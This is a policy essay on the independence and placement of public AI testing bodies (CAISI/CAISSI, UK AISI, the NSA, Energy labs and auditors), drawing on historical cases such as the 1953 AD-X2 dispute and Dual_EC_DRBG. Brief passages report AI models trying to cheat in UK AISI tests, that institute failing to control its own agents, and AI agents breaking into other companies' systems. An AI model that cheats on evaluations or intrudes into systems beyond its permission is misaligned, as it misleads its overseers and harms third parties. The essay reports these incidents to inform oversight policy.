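The Bureau had no power over Ritchie, but in February 1953 the Post Office used the Bureau's tests to issue a fraud order that stopped his company from doing business by mail. Sinclair Weeks, the new Commerce Secretary, had chaired the board of a company that used AD-X2 and liked it. He persuaded the postmaster general to suspend the order. In late March one of Weeks's assistant secretaries asked the Bureau's director, Allen Astin, to resign.

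Weeks complained that the Bureau had ignored "the play of the market place". He also cited private tests that he thought made the customers' praise credible. Physics Today reported at the time that Weeks and his associates had told journalists they would have replaced Astin even without the dispute. The cover of the National Bureau of Standards' *Report on Battery Additives* (1953), dated 16 April, also reserved the report's public release to Weeks's Commerce Department.

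Scientists protested immediately. The council of the American Physical Society declared that a scientist must work "without shading his conclusions under political or other pressures", according to APS News' *This Month in Physics History* (2024). Nearly 400 of the Bureau's staff threatened to leave, and NIST says their departure would have ended several programmes of military importance. The Bureau's visiting committee, an outside body that Congress had set up to oversee it, demanded that Weeks take Astin back. Some of its members doubted Astin and had considered using the affair to replace him, but they came to see that more than his job was at stake.

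On 17 April Weeks let Astin stay while the National Academy of Sciences reviewed the tests. The Academy's panel of 11 scientists called the tests "excellent" and agreed that AD-X2 was "without merit", as Physics Today's *Jeffries Committee Upholds NBS* (1953) reports. Astin remained director until 1969.

The Bureau kept its director but lost the argument over the product. At Senate hearings in June, Republican senators asked why experienced businessmen kept buying AD-X2 if it did nothing. Astin replied that this was a question for market research, which the Bureau did not do. The committee concluded that the additive's value remained unresolved. The Post Office cited the committee's view when it cancelled the fraud order, and Ritchie could keep selling it.

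NIST's *Testing Can Be Troublesome* describes a milder case from 1946. The Bureau's director had written to two magazines to correct their claims about a waterproofing paint, and more than 20,000 people asked for information about it. After the governor of Georgia complained on behalf of would-be distributors, the Commerce Secretary withdrew the letter, although nobody had questioned the Bureau's results. Tests for regulators cost the Bureau about $25,000 in 1952, or 0.05 per cent of its budget, so a laboratory can get into serious political trouble over a very small part of its work.

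### CAISSI and the White House

CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, lost two directors in 2026. The first, Collin Burns, had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reports that a Commerce official said the department had decided to go in a different direction. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the government removed Burns after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. Anthropic was in a dispute with the administration because it had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models. Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science, resigned after three months.

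None of these reports links either departure to a test result. That makes Burns's removal harder to contest than Astin's, because the Academy's panel could examine whether the Bureau had tested AD-X2 properly, but no scientific panel can settle whether a president should accept a director who used to work for a company he dislikes.

The publication dispute is closer to the 1953 case. In June 2026, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISSI to pause its public reports on models while the administration implemented Executive Order 14409. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, summarising a Wall Street Journal report, says officials were increasingly worried that people could use advanced models to launch cyber attacks or develop biological weapons.

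The concern that published evaluations could help attackers is reasonable, but it is a better reason to withhold details than to withhold everything. A detailed report on how a model's safeguards fail could help someone defeat them, and criminals can learn from a high score alone which model is worth stealing. UK AISI had published hacking scores for Claude Mythos Preview two months earlier without explaining how to carry out the attacks.

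Republican Senator Ted Budd objected to the pause, although he supported the order's aims and praised the NSA's expertise. In his letter of 26 June, he asked the White House to let CAISSI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISSI's reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products.

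The Associated Press overstated the pause when it reported, in a story ABC News carried in November, that CAISSI had stopped publishing its research. NIST's list of CAISSI news includes assessments of three Chinese models published after the pause began: GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. CAISSI also published guidance on handling incidents during AI training and testing. The list shows no separate assessment of an American model since the joint tests with Britain in 2024. The pause may therefore have held back reports CAISSI was about to start publishing, or it may have changed little that the public could see.

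American models still appear in the reports as comparisons. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 gives Mythos Preview 57 per cent on ExploitBench, against 21 per cent for the Chinese model. A government that reports mainly on its rivals' products may choose results that make its own country look good. The GLM-5.2 assessment is fairly reassuring because it includes findings in the Chinese model's favour. For example, no publicly available attack hijacked the model when it worked as an agent, and it did as well as Claude Opus 4.8 on hard science questions.

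Under the administration's own AI plan, CAISSI was supposed to study whether Chinese models censor answers or repeat Communist Party positions, and to publish the results where appropriate. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, complained in August that CAISSI had stopped publishing such results. The GLM-5.2 assessment has no section on the subject. The security reasons for the June pause do not obviously apply to these results, since a finding that a chatbot repeats propaganda would not help a hacker.

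In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites the news site The Information. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A White House official said that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that CAISSI's leaders needed to be closer to where the government makes decisions on AI. Six months earlier, the Commerce Secretary had reportedly invited Cairncross and Kratsios to help manage CAISSI. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

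Supporters think this closeness could bring CAISSI more prominence and perhaps more money. They have a good argument, because even a fully independent laboratory is useless if nobody asks for its results before deciding. In June, CAISSI seems to have tested Anthropic's newest model days before the government forced the model offline, and the tests appear to have had little influence.

Critics fear that officials could alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry. An informal arrangement makes such changes harder to detect, because no document sets out who may see a draft, ask for changes or stop its release. CAISSI could reduce this risk and keep most of the benefit of being close to the White House if its testers recorded their results and reasoning before anyone there saw them.

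### The British institute inside a ministry

UK AISI is also close to the centre of government. Jade Leung advised the prime minister on AI while she was the institute's chief technology officer. In September 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, became its interim director. Transformer considers the institute more influential across government than CAISI, partly because regulators use its findings.

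UK AISI's close ties have not stopped it from publishing. It has reported on the hacking abilities of American models, their attempts to cheat, and its own failure to control its agents in July 2026. Ministers may find such reports easier to accept because Britain has fewer AI companies of its own to protect.

The ministry can still decide what the institute studies, even if it never alters a result. When the government changed "Safety" to "Security" in the institute's name in February 2025, it announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute's freedom to publish also seems to depend more on ministers' consent than on law, so the next government could treat it differently.

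### The random-number generator Dual_EC_DRBG

A security agency may know more about a danger than any civilian laboratory, but it also has its own interests. The NSA protects American government communications and breaks into foreign ones. In 2006 NIST published a standard with four methods of generating random numbers for encryption, one of which, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA.

Encryption depends on numbers that an eavesdropper cannot guess. A generator produces them from a secret value, its state, which changes after every output. Dual_EC_DRBG uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a type of curve on which mathematicians can add one point to another. Multiplying a point by a whole number means adding it to itself that many times. This is easy for a computer, but working backwards to find the number is practically impossible. If s is the current state and x(...) is a point's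 horizontal coordinate, the generator works roughly like this:

output = x(s × Q), without its first 16 bits

next state = x(s × P)

The standard specified P and Q but did not show how the NSA had chosen them. Suppose the person who chose them knew a number e for which P = e × Q. That person could take one output, try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits, and so recover the point s × Q. Multiplying it by e gives:

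e × (s × Q) = s × (e × Q) = s × P

The horizontal coordinate of s × P is the generator's next state, from which anyone can calculate all its later outputs. A spy who knew e could then work out encryption keys that relied on those outputs.

Microsoft researchers Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson pointed this out in August 2007. They did not accuse anyone of knowing e, and NIST kept the generator in its standard. The security company RSA had made the generator the default in one of its software products, so the weakness could affect people who had never heard of the generator.

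In September 2013 newspapers reported on documents that Edward Snowden had taken from the NSA. The documents described efforts to weaken encryption standards, and The New York Times connected them with this generator. Nobody has publicly proved that the NSA knew e. NIST advised people to stop using the generator within days of the reports and later removed it from the standard.

NIST's visiting committee, the successor to the one that had defended Astin, asked outside experts to investigate. In 2014 they recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers. Federal law still required NIST to consult the NSA on security standards. The experts accepted that NIST might seek the NSA's advice, but they wanted it to be, in effect, an informed customer, able to judge that advice and reject it when necessary. In 2016 NIST published a formal process for its encryption standards, with public drafts and comment.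 That year it also opened a public contest to find encryption methods that could resist quantum computers.

### The NSA's part in judging AI models

Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA helps develop classified tests of hacking ability and set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The Federation of American Scientists points out that the NSA's director makes the final decision on whether a model has crossed it. According to Budd, the director also decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers.

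The NSA has the best technical claim to evaluating frontier AI, because few other agencies know as much about hacking. It also needs to keep the test questions secret, but that doesn't require keeping the standard secret. NIST keeps the photographs in its face recognition tests secret and still publishes its measures, its scores and the developers' names.

Shumow and Ferguson could find the weakness in Dual_EC_DRBG because NIST had published the method. If the NSA chooses its threshold badly, outside researchers will have no similar opportunity to find the mistake. The NSA may also want to use the models it judges. Mitchell cites an Axios report that the agency was using Mythos Preview in April 2026. An agency that benefits from a model's hacking ability might prefer to keep that ability secret, although no public evidence suggests that the NSA has misjudged a model for this reason.

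A mistake would do limited harm for now, because a company does not need the NSA's approval to release a model. The double role would matter more if Congress or the president later made the threshold a condition of release.

The Federation of American Scientists wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research and development centres as outside assessors. Its candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which already have secure facilities and do not depend on developers for money. The agencies would still make the final decision. These centres would be well protected from commercial pressure but less protected from pressure by the NSA, because they already work with the agencies whose judgements they would check. Brookhaven's independence was similarly limited when it reviewed Sandia's reactor code, because the Nuclear Regulatory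 Commission paid both laboratories.

### Pressure from developers

A developer can usually influence an institute without complaining about its reports. UK AISI and CAISI depend on voluntary access to closed models, and both know that an angry company could give them less time with its next one. Staff might therefore soften a sentence without being asked. UK AISI did report that every OpenAI and Anthropic model in its study had tried to cheat, which suggests that this pressure has not been decisive, though outsiders can't see what it chose to leave out.

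Developers sometimes want a strong public laboratory. Shortly before the June pause, OpenAI called on the government to strengthen CAISSI. A company has good reason to prefer a technical office with predictable methods if its release might otherwise depend on a struggle between White House advisers.

Hiring creates personal conflicts of interest. Someone who has just left a developer may own shares in it, have friends there or hope to return. But experience at a developer, like Paul Christiano's at OpenAI, also makes such people valuable to CAISI. American ethics rules generally bar federal employees from working on matters that affect their own investments, and often bar them for a year from matters involving a recent employer.

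Recusal rules work better for an engineer than for a director. An engineer from Anthropic can test Google's models while a colleague tests Anthropic's. A director who had to stay out of every decision about Anthropic would miss much of CAISI's most important work. This would have been a legitimate concern about Burns, but the reports of his removal mention the administration's hostility towards Anthropic instead.

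Staff who plan to leave soon may also have a conflict of interest. Many of UK AISI's specialists have two-year appointments, and the companies they test are among their most likely future employers. A waiting period before joining those companies, like the one for some senior bank examiners, would help but would also make short government jobs less attractive. An institute could instead ask staff to declare job talks with developers and move them to other work while the talks continue. When the NRC checks its laboratories for conflicts, it already asks about planned work as well as past work.

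The tests may come from a company with commercial interests. In October 2026 Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. Scale developed it with CAISSI under a research agreement announced in February 2025. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the government chose the subject, experts selected the questions and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them.

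Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They answered around half the questions correctly on average, and the best reached about 67 per cent. Models usually answered even when they identified a possible harmful use for a question. Scale's researchers had expected more refusals when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

CAISSI might have needed years to build such a test with its own small staff. But Scale sells testing services to companies as well as governments, and Meta, which develops AI models, bought 49 per cent of Scale in 2025. Scale says it has kept the questions away from the models. If a model from Meta or one of Scale's customers did unusually well on the test, outsiders would want to know who had seen the questions.

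CAISSI can reduce this risk without rebuilding the test. Its staff could write extra questions that Scale never sees and check whether the models rank in the same order on both sets. They could also regrade a sample of answers. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that the government has to analyse the results and make the policy decisions. It can do so properly only if CAISSI's chemists understand how the scores were produced.

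### Which protections worked

A fixed term protects a director less than it appears to. Members of the NRC serve five-year terms, but President Trump fired one in 2025. Astin had no fixed term, and he kept his job because hundreds of his staff, who did work the military needed, were ready to resign if he was removed. CAISI probably has fewer than 70 people, and an administration that wanted less testing might not mind losing them.

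Outside review has a better record. It restored confidence in the Bureau's tests in 1953 and led NIST to change how it wrote encryption standards after 2013. In both cases the reviewers had technical work to examine and came from outside the department or agency under suspicion. But both reviews came after the damage was done. The review of Dual_EC_DRBG came six years after Shumow and Ferguson's warning. Reviewers who checked a sample of tests every year might find a problem before it became a scandal, and reviewers with security clearances could do the same for classified tests.

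The Bureau and CAISSI have both lacked a secure right to publish their findings. Under the Bureau's old policy, the agency that requested a test owned the report and could decide whether anyone else saw it. In 2026 the White House paused CAISSI's reports with only an instruction. METR has a stronger right to publish what it learns inside Anthropic than CAISSI has to publish its own assessments. A law could require CAISSI to release at least a summary of each assessment within a set time, and to state publicly when it withholds something for security reasons.

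Transformer argues that writing CAISSI's role into law, as a bill before Congress called the AI Security and Innovation Act would do, would help protect it from political influence. A legal basis would make CAISSI harder to abolish quietly, but the Bureau already had one when Weeks dismissed Astin in 1953. The visiting committee was the more useful legal protection then, because its members did not depend on Weeks and had the standing to tell him he was wrong.

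## Where a public AI laboratory should sit

A laboratory's place in government determines who sets its budget, appoints its director and can hold back its reports. For AI testing, American lawmakers and think tanks have variously proposed strengthening CAISI, using the Energy Department's laboratories, creating a new research centre run by a contractor, or licensing private auditors. The European Commission relies partly on its own scientists.

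### Strengthening CAISSI by law

The AI Security and Innovation Act would give CAISSI a basis in law and authorise $20 million a year for it from fiscal year 2027 to 2032. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money each year. The full $20 million would be less than the $26 million that IFP considers the minimum for a useful centre.

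The bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called the sum "insufficient". He proposed $100 million a year and an end to the cap on specialist hires, then withdrew both amendments. According to Transformer, he did so because a procedural rule barred the bill from exceeding a $20 million ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee. FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that the White House science adviser has also told lawmakers the centre would benefit from more resources. A larger budget therefore has support in both Congress and the White House.

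The bill would mostly let CAISSI continue its present work with more security. It would also require a study of whether CAISSI needs more powers and whether it should move from NIST to another Commerce Department office or become a separate agency within the department.

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a broader draft by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan (2026), would go much further. It proposes giving CAISSI $100 million a year for three years. CAISSI could also charge fees to large developers and to the auditors it licensed, and spend the money without waiting for Congress. It could pay specialists up to the vice president's salary. Its director would have the right to take part in White House discussions of AI policy and to send assessments directly to the National Security Council. Those rights might have given CAISSI's tests more weight in June 2026, when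 the government forced Anthropic's newest model offline.

The section of the draft that creates the centre would expire after three years, which would make it hard to recruit people for longer than that. Information that companies provide to help the centre with its duties could not become public without their consent, and no government could use it to regulate them. Companies would probably share more on these terms, but a tester who learned of a serious danger this way might be unable to tell anyone with the power to act on it.

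Obernolte and Trahan never introduced the whole draft. It would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, which most Democrats found too broad, according to Transformer. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports an AI safety group's complaint that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In July the sponsors moved the rules on audits and transparency into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, according to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026). Its requirements vary with the size of the developer, and it too would replace differing state rules with national ones, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

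Any bill that has not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Democrats won control of Congress in November, so any new version will probably have to leave more room for state laws.

The best argument against keeping CAISSI in the Commerce Department is that the department's main job is to help American business grow. NASA also had a duty to help industry when it worked on windshear, but the radar makers stood to gain from evidence that windshear was dangerous. An AI company gains nothing from evidence that its newest model is dangerous, and a department that wants to export American AI may not welcome that evidence either. Some lawmakers have therefore considered moving CAISSI to the Department of Energy, War or State.

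### Using the Energy Department's laboratories

In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would create a compulsory testing programme in the Department of Energy. A company could not release an advanced AI system without taking part, and would have to hand over its code, training data and weights on request. Violations would carry a fine of at least $1 million a day. CAISSI has none of these powers, and neither the AI Security and Innovation Act nor the Obernolte–Trahan draft would give its testers a right to a model's weights.

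The department's laboratories have secure buildings, some of the world's largest supercomputers and people who design nuclear weapons. These designers can judge whether a model's answer would really help someone build a bomb. Few people outside government could make that judgment or would be allowed to discuss it. A laboratory could also run a model on its own supercomputer, without sending secret questions to the developer's servers, if the developer supplied the weights.

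The department has already worked with AI companies in this way. Its National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear arsenal, began testing Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in 2024. The two later built a filter to separate dangerous conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. The government could not share classified information with Anthropic, and Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations with the government, so they tested the filter on invented conversations. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that the filter had classified 96 per cent of them correctly in early tests. Real conversations may be harder to classify, because people who want to build a weapon have reason to disguise their questions.

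In July 2024, Los Alamos National Laboratory and OpenAI announced plans for a biology study to measure how much GPT-4o could help people with practical laboratory tasks, such as growing cells. A written test cannot measure this well, because someone who knows the right procedure may still fail to carry it out.

But the department also wants these companies' help. In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to put its models on a Los Alamos supercomputer for scientists at three weapons laboratories to use. That November, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which directs the department and other science agencies to adopt AI. *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump's science directives* (Long, 2025) reports that the energy secretary and other officials met 24 technology companies in December, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, to coordinate the work.

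A laboratory that relies on a company's model for its research would find it awkward to report that the model was unsafe. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has faced the same difficulty with the same laboratories, and its conflict rules apply only to work it commissions. A testing programme for AI would need similar rules. The department could publish each laboratory's agreements with AI companies and assign each test to a laboratory with no agreement with the developer. That may become impossible if the leading companies work with every laboratory that has weapons expertise.

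A more modest arrangement would avoid much of the conflict. CAISSI could run the weapons tests that IFP expects it to develop with the department, and also write the reports. The laboratories would then contribute their knowledge without having to judge a partner.

### A research centre run by a contractor

The Commerce Department could instead sponsor a new FFRDC. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes one that would develop tests, evaluate American and foreign models, and advise on export controls. CAISI would oversee it.

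The main attraction is easier hiring, because the new centre, like the national laboratories, would be free of federal pay limits and hiring rules. By the proposal's estimate, new PhDs at AI companies often receive twice the maximum pay of most government workers, and senior researchers at least five times as much. The centre probably still could not match the companies' pay, but its supporters hope that freedom to choose important problems and publish the results would make up some of the difference. They point out that many leading researchers have looked for university jobs despite much lower salaries.

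The centre's freedom to publish would depend on its contract. A department could put pressure on a contractor that relied on it for nearly all its income, so the contract would have to state what the centre may publish and how long the government may delay publication.

The Federation of American Scientists offers two sizes. A prototype with dozens of researchers and support staff would cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. For the full version, it gives Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute as a comparison, with about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million. That comes to about $186,000 per person, including everything else the institute buys. IFP allows about $350,000 for each CAISSI employee before computing costs. At that rate, 700 people would cost:

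700 × $350,000 = $245 million

A full-sized laboratory that paid enough to attract AI specialists would therefore probably cost much more than the comparison suggests.

A new centre would also open late. The proposal's two most recent examples took about 12 to 18 months to go from the first public notice to full operation or the award of a contract. Models took only about a year to master most of UK AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, so a centre announced at the start of that year might not have opened by the end.

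The October 2026 plan by the Federation of American Scientists would have existing centres check the government's classified hacking tests. An advantage of this plan is that existing centres could start sooner than new ones. The candidates also include centres run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. The procedure would follow FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services, in which outside assessors examine a service and officials decide whether to approve it.

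The two proposals are not entirely consistent. The first argues that existing centres cannot meet Commerce's needs, citing the Software Engineering Institute's focus on defence as an example, while the second names it as a possible assessor. The institute could be suited to checking a hacking test but not to studying how models behave in medicine or finance.

FFRDCs have other known problems. The Energy Department tightened supervision of its laboratories after complaints about poor management, then faced complaints that it was micromanaging them. Centres can also drift into work outside their purpose, and agencies have renewed contracts without carefully considering the alternatives. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspector general found a similar lack of market research in that agency's agreements with laboratories.

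### Scientists inside the enforcement body

The European Commission employs its own scientists at the Joint Research Centre, which began in the 1950s as a nuclear research organisation and now covers many fields. In 2023 the Commission opened the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency there to help enforce the Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms. The centre's staff study how the largest platforms recommend videos, posts and products. They also examine the companies' own risk assessments and advise on what data to request.

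This arrangement puts technical staff close to officials with legal powers. If a scientist at the centre needs a company's records to understand an algorithm, colleagues at the Commission can order the company to provide them. CAISI can only ask companies for such records. The Commission could use the same arrangement under the AI Act, which lets it demand information about general-purpose models.

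The centre's effect on enforcement is hard to isolate, because the Commission issues its decisions in its own name. In December 2025 the Commission issued its first fine under the Digital Services Act, €120 million against the social network X, for misleading blue ticks on accounts, an inadequate archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers seeking data. Investigators could establish most of this without analysing an algorithm. Cases about whether a recommendation system harms children depend much more on the expertise the centre was created to provide.

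Critics of France's nuclear merger objected that managers could put pressure on their own experts, and the same objection applies to this model. The Commission also has an interest in the results, since it wants Europe to build a stronger AI industry. It could reduce the problem by publishing its scientists' analysis alongside each decision, with trade secrets removed, so that outsiders could see where a decision departs from the analysis.

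### The White House accord

*White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the Trump administration has so far preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, and that the vice president praised this approach when the administration announced its accord with the industry on 29 September 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the accord. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently reported that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems.

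The accord had no dates at first, but in December the companies accepted deadlines, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
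| 31 January 2027 | Adopt internal minimum standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of its board to check that it is keeping these promises |

The commitments are voluntary. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet every date in the table before an auditor had tested anything.

The auditors' task may also be too narrow. Under the accord, they assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). An auditor who checked only whether software matched its design would have passed Boeing's MCAS, which did what its designers had programmed it to do when it responded to a faulty sensor by pushing a plane's nose down.

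A government task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, agreed on the dates with the companies. The task force reports to President Trump, who has political ties to some of the companies. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. Nothing suggests that the accord was affected by the gift, but the gift is a good reason to have somebody other than the White House judge whether the companies have complied.

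### Who would check the auditors

The accord does not define who may conduct an audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. An auditor might examine controls it helped to design, or agree to leave the biggest risks out of scope. The gap Desai describes is real, though she runs an audit firm and would benefit from rules that favoured accredited firms like hers. Another auditor makes a similar case in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), arguing that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones.

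Obernolte and Trahan would have CAISSI license the auditors. An applicant would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit a plan for its tests and for keeping them up to date. Each developer with a frontier model and more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to hire a licensed auditor within a year and undergo a new audit every six months.

The auditor would have a legal right to see unredacted records, question staff and examine systems. The company could impose narrow security restrictions, but the auditor would have to describe any important ones in its report to CAISSI. If new information undermined a favourable finding, the auditor would have seven days to tell CAISSI. CAISSI could order a second audit to see whether it produced the same results, and would have to revoke an auditor's licence if models the auditor had approved turned out to be inadequately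 protected, or if the auditor's methods became obsolete.

These powers are much stronger than those of today's embedded evaluators, whose access depends on the companies' consent. But Transformer notes that the draft would not force a company to follow its auditor's recommendations.

The draft also requires auditors to decide more than they can measure. They must judge whether a company has reduced catastrophic risk to an "acceptable" level, defined as one where the model's expected benefits outweigh the risk. Catastrophic risk means a material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. Two auditors could agree on the chance of such a disaster and still reach opposite conclusions because they disagreed about how much good the model would do. An elected government or a regulator should decide how much risk is acceptable, as the Atomic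 Energy Commission did in 1973 when it set the temperature limit for fuel cladding.

The company would still choose its auditor under this draft, so an auditor known to be strict might lose business to a more lenient one. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors, collect fees from developers and assign an auditor to each job, so that a company could not reward a lenient auditor with more work. But the fees would be optional, so the companies with the most to hide could stay out. Congress could close this gap by having the clearinghouse assign auditors for the compulsory audits in the Obernolte–Trahan draft.

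The clearinghouse proposal also warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies. The clearinghouse would have the same weakness. A president who disliked an audit could pressure the officials who chose the auditor, although it would be harder to influence several private firms than one government laboratory.

Whoever supervised the auditors would need enough staff to catch a bad audit, which the small FAA office that oversaw Boeing did not have. If a law covered six companies and required two audits of each per year, CAISSI would receive 12 reports a year. It could read all of them and repeat the most important tests from three or four, using questions that neither the company nor the auditor had seen. If auditors did not know which reports CAISSI would choose for retesting, they would have a reason to be careful with every one.

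CAISSI would need its own testers for this, and other arrangements would need them too. Federal rules allow a department to create an FFRDC only if it has enough expertise to evaluate the FFRDC's work. If the Energy Department's laboratories tested models made by their own partners, someone outside the department would have to be able to question the results. Congress could increase CAISSI's budget and staff before deciding whether to create a new laboratory or move CAISSI, since the money would be useful either way.
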